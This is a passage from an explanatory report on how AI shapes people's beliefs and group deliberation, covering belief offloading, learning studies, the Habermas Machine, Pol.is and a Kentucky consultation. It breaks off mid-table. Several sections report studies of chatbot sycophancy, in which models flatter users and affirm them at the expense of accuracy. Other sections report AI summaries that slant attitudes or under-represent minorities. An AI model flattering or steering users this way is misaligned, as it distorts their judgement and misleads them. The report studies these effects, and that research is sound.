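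Outside the laboratory, Spiro compared forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and found no sign that the models' errors had spread to the forecasters. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards what LLMs predicted (a correlation of 0.20), but this was because both were moving towards what actually happened. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

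Spiro also found that people and LLMs had similar biases before ChatGPT existed. Across five subject areas, the pattern of the crowd's errors correlated at 0.87 with that of the models' errors. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but LLMs may have learned some of these biases from human writing. If so, evidence that people and AI make the same mistakes doesn't by itself show that people got them from the AI.

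### When is convergence a good thing?

People's beliefs also become more alike when they learn the truth. If AI taught everyone in France that antibiotics do nothing against flu, opinions there would vary less and fewer people would take antibiotics needlessly. Even ordinary discussion brings opinions closer together, as it did in the groups of three studied by Li and colleagues. Measuring how similar beliefs are doesn't show whether people have converged on the right answer, so researchers also need to measure accuracy.

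Differences in people's errors help only when a group combines its members' judgements, as the diversity prediction theorem implies. If one patient takes an antibiotic for flu and a neighbour refuses one for a bacterial infection, their opposite mistakes help neither of them, but a good shared adviser would help both.

Convergence on expert opinion also depends on whether people trust the AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans to accept a consensus view among economists that they disagreed with. It was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their party. If members of one party trust an accurate AI and members of the other don't, it could bring only the first group closer to expert opinion.

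In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that some sameness could lead to more new ideas. When AI explains biology and economics in the same plain style, people can more easily combine ideas from the two, so variety may shrink within each field but grow across them. Ghafouri expects this only if people question and rework the AI's output instead of accepting it. The argument is theoretical, and the metaphor study gives some reason for caution, since variety fell when people left the ideas to AI.

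Some disagreement is worth keeping, mainly because a community often doesn't know yet which of its beliefs are wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, cited by Kirsten and colleagues, argued in 2010 that a scientific community that agrees too early can settle on the worse of two theories because nobody goes on testing the better one. Early agreement does little harm on a question with a well-tested answer, such as what antibiotics do. It could do much more harm on a new housing policy, where a town may need some residents to keep looking for problems after most have made up their minds.

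## Does help from AI weaken people's judgement, or flatter it?

A town's residents can keep finding problems with a housing policy only if some of them still judge it for themselves. People who let an AI do their thinking may stop testing their beliefs and get out of practice. An AI that agrees with its users causes a different problem by making untested assumptions feel tested.

### Letting an AI settle a belief

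*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for letting an AI settle what one believes without judging it oneself. Saving a password on a computer offloads only information. Offloading a belief goes further because people act on their beliefs and may have to defend them.

The definition has three conditions:

1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI's answer or the way it framed the question.
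2. The person then reasons or acts as if the belief were true.
3. The belief lasts and goes on guiding the person in other situations.

For example, someone asks an AI to help word a message to their partner about the partner's behaviour. If the AI helps only with the wording, the user has offloaded only the writing. But suppose it adds that the partner was inconsiderate, and the user concludes that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and makes later decisions about the relationship on that basis. Other beliefs about the partner may also change. Some beliefs support many others, so a person who lets an AI decide which news sources are reliable will also take on much of what those sources report.

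An offloaded belief can also reach people who never used the AI. Someone may repeat an AI's argument for a policy to friends, who assume it is that person's own considered opinion. This is only a possibility, since Guingrich and colleagues ran no experiment.

Belief offloading has been contrasted with ordinary testimony, in which one person passes on a belief to another, on the grounds that an AI puts together a claim the user would not have reached alone. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who interprets a patient's test results also reaches a conclusion the patient could not have reached. But a doctor has a licence and a reputation to lose, which gives patients a reason for trust that fluent wording does not. People can also use an AI without offloading their beliefs to it, for example by asking it to collect arguments for and against a policy and then making their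 own judgement.

### When relying on AI is reasonable

Nobody can check everything they believe, and deferring to a reliable source is often the most rational choice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is harmful in itself. People who use GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but they still get where they want to go. On this view, losing a skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately, to judge what is important to them, or to act on that judgement.

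Deferring to an AI can also be the more accurate choice. By the earlier calculation from the COVID-19 experiment, people whose adviser was right 90% of the time would do better to copy its answer than to weigh its arguments themselves. So the fact that people are trusting a machine isn't enough to make offloading bad. It can be bad because people often don't know how reliable the AI is on the question in front of them, and because they may need their own judgement when the AI is wrong or unavailable. For a group, the harm also depends on how many members defer to the same AI, as with the voters who copied its answer.

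### Learning and reasoning with AI

Some of the best-known evidence that AI weakens thinking comes from asking people about their own thinking. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes two such studies. In one, by Gerlich, heavier users of AI tools reported weaker critical thinking. In the other, by Lee and colleagues, workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more. Neither study shows that AI caused the differences, since people who dislike mental effort may use AI more. Self-reports can also be misleading. In a study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, students who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

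Experiments give better evidence of cause. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. Participants researched a subject, such as gardening, with either an LLM or a web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. LLM users spent less time on the task, wrote sparser advice and felt that they had learned less deeply. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, both groups had the same facts available in some of the experiments, so missing information can't explain the whole difference. The remaining explanation is that people who read a finished summary do less to find and connect the facts themselves.

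People rated the depth of their own learning, but others judged the advice they wrote. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found the advice based on LLM searches less helpful, informative and trustworthy. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the writers' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might put in more effort with either tool.

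Zhi and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI help matters. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council deciding whether to drop its lawsuits against a company that had contaminated the town's water, in exchange for the company addressing the problem. Participants had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source could be trusted, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

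Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They were randomly assigned to have access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had access to all seven documents.

When people had only 10 minutes, early help from the chatbot was useful. Average scores were 3.80 for people who had it at the start, 3.49 for people who had it throughout, and 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays than people who had the chatbot from the start. The extra time helped those who began on their own a great deal but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start, who also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

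Reasoning was most balanced when people worked on their own first and then used the chatbot. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot only at the end made about as many valid arguments as those without it, but divided them more evenly between the two sides. A councillor with a free evening would therefore probably do better to read the papers before consulting the AI, while one with ten minutes before the vote should probably start with the AI. The councillor might not notice the difference, because people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied between conditions. The experiment used only one scenario, and it scored how well people argued, not whether they made the right decision.

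Thinking before using AI is not the best approach for every task. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), teams that had AI while searching for ideas received an average creativity rating of 4.88, compared with 4.52 for teams that had it only while choosing between ideas and 4.39 for teams without it. Having AI throughout worked as well as having it early. But Zhi and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues in which writers who used an LLM throughout came up with ideas that were less original than those of writers who used it only in the second half.

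AI can also help people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials, with 955 students in total, and found that personalised LLM learning aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation. But the review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the results varied so much that the next trial could plausibly find a large gain or a sizeable loss. *The calculator analogy* summarises four larger reviews from 2025, which also found mostly positive effects on learning. In one of them, students' gains in autonomy were smaller and more fragile than their gains in knowledge. An average that combines tutors that make students practise with chatbots that hand them summaries is a poor guide to the effect of either.

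### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives an everyday example: a chatbot will probably agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and also with someone who asks whether films are getting shorter.

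Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training a chatbot on their ratings can unintentionally pass this preference on. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. They now also use other methods, such as training on written principles, but Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback still plays a central part. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to replies that were more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

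An AI's agreement can mislead even a careful person. Suppose a user thinks a hunch has a 50% chance of being right, and assumes that the AI agrees with right ideas twice as often as with wrong ones. If the user treats each agreement as independent evidence, each one doubles the odds that the hunch is right, so the user is 89% sure after three agreements and 97% sure after five. But if the AI actually agrees with wrong ideas as often as with right ones, the user should still be at 50%.

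United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model of a similar process, in which even a perfectly rational user can come to hold a false belief. In the model, the AI affirms a hunch, the user grows more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models took the user's side. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, the models still affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

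The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the agreeable AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the disapproving one. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

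People still preferred the agreeable AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher on intelligence and empathy relative to the average person. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

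The effects may also build up. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave users emotional support straight away, but over time it made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Someone who avoids friends for this reason also hears fewer objections from them.

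Many of these comparisons use chatbots that researchers had told to agree or disagree, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from the agreeable AI making people more stubborn rather than the disapproving one making them more apologetic.

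### A sycophantic adviser that made people less extreme

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with no advice. About 1,500 people each made 10 of 30 kinds of decision, such as choosing how much to invest, choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or estimating a tax bill. They first indicated which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot, starting with a ready-made message that stated their leaning and that they could edit.

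The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, but people who leaned in opposite directions still moved closer together. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without AI and about 0.81 apart after the chat. Of 249 experts, 82.3% had predicted that they would move further apart, which is what should have happened if people took the chatbot's points at face value. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

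In a third condition, the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its points supported the user. The gap between the two sides was about the same as without AI, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount a chatbot's flattery on average and still learn from the facts and objections it offers. Consistent with this, opinions in their study converged more when the AI raised more opposing arguments. They also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, perhaps because the regular users knew what to expect. The user in the calculation above overestimated how much the AI's agreement meant, and experience may correct that mistake.

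The experiment weakens the claim that any flattering AI drives people to extremes, but it doesn't contradict the findings on personal conflicts. People have less pride at stake in a tax estimate than in a quarrel with a friend, and a conversation of at most four minutes is too short to reveal a spiral that takes weeks to develop. When a group's views converge, its members can also end up sharing the same mistakes.

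The same researchers sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, though most were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its own models, which could be true even without a trend across many companies.

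### How often people hand over judgement

Anthropic looked for signs of these problems in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values.

| Risk to the user | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
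| Value judgements that are not really the user's own | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of risk. The overall rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, and close to zero in software development. If 1 in 1,300 conversations is a severe case of the first kind, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 such cases daily.

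These figures count conversations that could have caused harm, not confirmed harm, and they come from a company studying its own product. Users often took an active part, asking Claude what to do or whether they were wrong and accepting the answer with little resistance. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, and regretted it afterwards.

The company would not have learned of the problem from users' ratings. In a separate set of rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had acted on advice that conflicted with their values, or on a value judgement that was not their own. But people who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated their conversations highly.

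### The price of disagreeing

A company that trains its chatbot to challenge people may lose their approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, then measured how often it agreed with a view the user had stated and, in a separate test, how accurate it was when a user kept pushing for a different answer.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's view | Accurate under pressure |
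|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one version of the AI, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the one with no special instructions. Putting accuracy first also had no clear benefit in these tasks. The final emails were about equally good across versions, and people changed their opinions about equally often, though those who had talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to end up less confident. Corrections matter more when the user is wrong about a fact, which neither task was designed to test.

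In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together, the two studies suggest that current models are already about as agreeable as users like. Competition for users may therefore not make sycophancy worse, but it gives companies little reason to reduce it.

### Designs that make people think

One remedy is for the AI to wait until users have given their own answer. The council experiment supports this when people have enough time. Zhi and colleagues cite similar evidence from mathematics, where students learned most from an LLM's explanations if they had tried the problems first. The reflective chatbot described earlier also makes people think first, but by asking questions.

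An AI may help people's judgement more by giving reasons against their view than by changing its tone. Rathje and colleagues found that it was one-sided facts that made people more extreme, and validation that made the conversation enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. An AI might therefore be able to present both sides while staying friendly and keeping its users. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery makes criticism easier to accept, so friendliness would help mainly by keeping people in the conversation. A colder style would not be enough, since Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies affected people's judgement just as much when worded in a neutral, machine-like way.

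Users can also protect themselves by hiding their own view or by asking the question both ways. If a chatbot agrees that films are getting longer, and then agrees that they are getting shorter, the user can tell that its agreement means little. These methods help only people who want their views tested. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because many users ask for a verdict or a ready-made message, and an AI can replace their judgement with its own just by giving them what they asked for.

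## Can AI help a group find agreement without hiding its disagreements?

An AI that works for a group can make its members seem to agree by leaving their disagreements out of its conclusion. It can't please them all by agreeing with each one, as a chatbot can with a single user.

Groups use AI in four main ways when they deliberate. It can map opinions by sorting people according to how they vote, or show people what the others really think. It can also summarise many comments or write a statement for the group to endorse, and in these two uses the AI chooses the words.

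### Mapping opinions

Pol.is is an open-source website for large consultations. People submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that unite these groups and the ones that divide them. The site limits how much each person can contribute and allows no direct replies. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes these rules as a way to keep people focused on arguments and not on who is making them.

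Like Community Notes, Pol.is distinguishes an idea that every group supports from one that is equally popular overall but supported by only one group. But votes on short statements leave out people's reasons, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out. One resident may oppose a wider road because of the noise and another because of the cost, but their votes look the same.

### The Habermas Machine

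An LLM can work with the reasons themselves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that does this on 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like this:

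1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each member's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
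6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.

How the system combines members' preferences affects whose view prevails. Suppose it has only two drafts, and the members would rate them as follows on a seven-point scale.

| | Three members | Two members | Average rating | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Draft B | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 2 of 5 |

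Draft B is acceptable to everyone, but a ranked vote chooses draft A. B would win if the group chose by average rating or by the rating of its least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, partly because members can't gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Groups preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Members also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the experiment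 doesn't show that the AI would beat a skilled one. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, writing a statement in seconds while people took several minutes.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers scored each group by the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

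In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and they stayed as divided as before. When a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, opinions converged by a similar amount, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI in particular.

The system took minority views into account. On average, 29% of members held the minority position, and the first statements gave that position a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. Software calculated these weights by placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", so they measure which way a statement leans, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. People's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

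Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website, but a representative sample of 200 people from the UK also took part in an online citizens' assembly. On five of the assembly's nine questions, opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. A slant in the AI could cause this. Groups whose statements leaned one way were not significantly more likely to move that way (p = 0.152), which makes a large slant less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

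### What critics and later studies found

Some critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine preferences all express a view of what deliberation is for. The example with two drafts supports this, because choosing between rankings and ratings looks like a technical decision but is a political one. Tessler and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

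Ordinary LLM summaries seem to represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States on ten public questions and had 4,500 other people judge AI summaries of them. It used these judgements to train an automatic judge, which then assessed summaries by 18 LLMs. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions and also varied with the order of the opinions. The automatic judge's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, so the general pattern is more reliable than the score of any one summary.

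One possible reason for the difference is that members of the Habermas Machine's groups could object to the first draft, while people whose comments end up in a consultation report usually can't. But the two studies measured representation differently, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Another option is to publish a selection of people's own comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) treats this as an election in which the comments are the candidates. A common fairness test for such elections is justified representation. If five comments are selected for a group of 100 people, each should represent about 20 of them. The test therefore requires that whenever 20 or more people all agree with the same comment, at least one of them agrees with a selected comment. This protects a sizeable minority from being left out entirely, but it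 doesn't protect a minority of ten.

Disagreement is easier to hide in larger groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a system seeking the approval of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But if one person at each table raises the same objection and every table's statement omits it, an objection shared by 100 people never reaches the clusters.

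Hiding who disagrees can also backfire. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways to help junior members who disagreed with their seniors. In one, an AI posted its own arguments against the emerging majority view, and the juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied. In the other, the AI also reworded the juniors' private messages and posted them under its own name, which hid who had written them. The juniors wrote more but felt less safe speaking up and less influential. According to *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), majority members discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine.

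*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a fair summary of the discussion will leave out their views.

### Discovering agreement or generating it

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should find agreement among positions people already hold rather than generate it by writing a consensus for them. People often overestimate how extreme their opponents are, so they may not notice what they have in common. Showing them the true spread of opinion can correct this, and Enríquez and colleagues call the mechanism "informational rather than persuasive". They cite an experiment by Braley and colleagues in which accurate pictures of the spread of opinion increased agreement across party lines and willingness to act together.

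The claim is most convincing when people's choices depend on each other. A resident may want a heat pump only if most of the street joins the scheme, and may wrongly believe that few neighbours would. Telling them how many would join can change their decision without changing what they want.

It is less clear why people change their position on the issue itself, as they seem to have done in the experiment by Braley and colleagues, whose paper has "Generating Consensus" in its title. Some may treat the majority's view as evidence, while others may want to fit in. A chart of opinions can prompt either response, and its designer may not know which.

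The Habermas Machine's written statements report what group members think, but they also changed what members thought. In two-thirds of discussions, people said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Reading other members' raw opinions had not brought groups together, so learning what others believed doesn't fully explain the effect.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect outside group deliberation. In the experiment, 2,004 people saw mock search results on debated health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes toward the summary's slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies, while those that stressed benefits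 had no clear effect on it. The researchers slanted the summaries deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that a balanced one would move people.

Discovery also requires someone to decide which of thousands of comments to display and how many groups to divide people into. Its main advantage is that people can check it more easily. A resident can look up who voted for a Pol.is statement and read it in the words of the person who wrote it, but can't easily tell which opinions an AI left out of a paragraph it wrote.

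### Do people who lose accept the result?

Groups often can't reach agreement, and then they need the losing side to accept the decision as fair, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by showing people the experiences behind opposing views.

In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Independently of this, about half saw a display that placed the interviewees according to their predicted support for each proposal. These participants had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could hear recordings of those people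 describing their experiences. Everyone then saw a simulated decision, which always went against their own vote.

| Effect of the display on people who had not been interviewed | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 (p = 0.06) |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 (p = 0.06) |

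The display increased people's trust in the process without measurably changing their support for the proposals. It also increased their respect for other participants, but not their willingness to talk to them.

The display raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed. Adding the study's estimate of the combined effect reduces the gain from 0.71 to about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. The interview made people feel more heard (0.51), but a town that interviewed residents and then showed them the display could gain less trust than the study's headline result.

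People without the display saw little more than a vote and a result, so a plain written explanation might also have raised trust. People who were willing to abide by an imaginary decision may not be willing to abide by a real one that affects someone's wages.

In the experiment, the researchers chose which profiles to include so that average support matched the result they had set in advance, making each decision look consistent with the display. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. The recordings were real, but the selection misrepresented the balance of opinion. One participant had suspected that the percentages were false, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The researchers needed this deception to study losing, but an operator could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision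 that most people oppose.

### A consultation in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, used AI in a large public consultation in early 2025. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents gave 1,034,868 responses to 3,940 ideas for the area's future, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*. They responded through Pol.is. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then organised the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that the project team estimated this saved 28 days of work.

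About 5% of the county's 150,000 residents took part. Because they chose to participate, their views may differ from those of other residents. Each participant responded about 131 times on average, which would cover only about 3% of the ideas, so almost everyone depended on the software for an overall picture.

*Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), prepared for the county's next development plan, separates ideas that all groups of voters liked, ideas they all disliked and ideas that divided them, so it does not treat every popular idea as a consensus. For example, residents broadly agreed that the area needed more affordable housing but had mixed views on rent regulation, mandates and taxes as ways to provide it. A summary that reported only the first finding would have suggested much more agreement than there was.

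The clearest documented use of the results was in decisions about the riverfront. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, said that redeveloping it emerged as a clear priority and that the county asked the federal government for funding on that basis. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) also includes the riverfront in one of its nine priority initiatives. This doesn't show that the county would have acted differently without the results.

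The influence on the rest of the plan is hard to trace, because eight volunteer groups combined the public's ideas with their own. The sentiment analysis lists walkability among the clearest priorities in all the data, with overwhelming support for more sidewalks. The plan's short descriptions of its initiatives mention a convention centre and an indoor sports complex but not sidewalks. Sidewalks may still be included in the development plan, which the county had not finished as of April 2026.

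### When everyone agrees and is wrong

If residents agree that they want a riverfront park, that is a good reason to build one, but if they agree that a new road will reduce traffic, they may still be wrong. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. Their online assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include.

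Mediation can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose five people judge independently whether the road will reduce traffic, each is right 60% of the time, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. If they split three to two, the majority has a 60% chance of being right. If all five agree, the chance is 88%. Now suppose they split three to two, read a well-written group statement and all come to agree with the majority. If nobody has learned a new fact, the chance that they are right is still 60%, but an outsider who assumes they judged independently would put it at 88%.

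Discussion can improve on this when members have different facts to share, as in the hiring experiment where groups had to pool what they knew. But measuring agreement doesn't show whether a group has pooled its knowledge or its minority has given in. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, opinions converged most in the groups that prepared with a reflective chatbot, but the convergence alone doesn't show which of these happened.

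A council can reduce this risk by recording members' opinions before any mediation and checking factual claims separately from the search for common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests giving participants balanced information vetted in advance, or letting them challenge each other's claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes. It also warns that such help could silence minority views or lead people to a conclusion someone else has chosen.

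## Who checks the checker?

A council that separates fact-checking from mediation still has to decide which checker to trust. An AI checker can make mistakes or favour its owner, and if the whole town relies on it, the same errors will mislead everyone.

### Five tools for checking claims

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that would check claims wherever people read them:

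- Notes across the web would extend the idea of Community Notes to any page. AI would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so a note could appear before anyone had rated it.
- Rhetoric highlighting would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim, with a one-line explanation of each.
- Track records would show how reliable a public figure's past statements have been.
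- Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from.
- Public tests would compare AI systems on qualities such as honesty, calibration and resistance to flattery.

Provenance tracing would work like this:

1. An AI splits a document into single claims and marks each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
2. It follows the citations behind each claim, then the citations behind those, and estimates the likely links where the author gave none.
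3. It scores the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite one another.
4. A public database stores the results, and people can endorse or dispute each link.
5. Readers tap on a claim to see a short summary or the whole tree of sources.

The University of Copenhagen's mistaken figure for GPT-5's diversity would be an easy case, because the tool would trace it directly to the scores in the paper by Wright and colleagues. Longer chains are harder because errors accumulate. If an AI gets each link right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six links in a six-link chain right only about 74% of the time.

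In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut propose a similar system but would score sources last. The shared record would contain only who claimed what, on what evidence, and who objected. Each reader or app would then decide whom to trust. A doctor and a vaccine sceptic could use the same record, though they might still draw opposite conclusions.

A track record takes four steps:

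1. An AI collects a person's public statements.
2. It takes a sample, records the dates, and sorts the statements into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. It compares the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did and when.
4. It gives a rating for each type of statement, and readers can look up how it reached that rating.

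The result might show that a politician is reliable on school budgets but regularly promises roads sooner than they are built. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) does part of this on a small scale by linking archived news reports to a list of past predictions about AI, including a well-known one about radiologists.

### Costs and weak points

Forethought made its cost estimates in December 2025, using prices at the time. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

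| Tool | Assumed work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes across the web | About 1,000 tokens per post | $0.01 to $0.10 per post |
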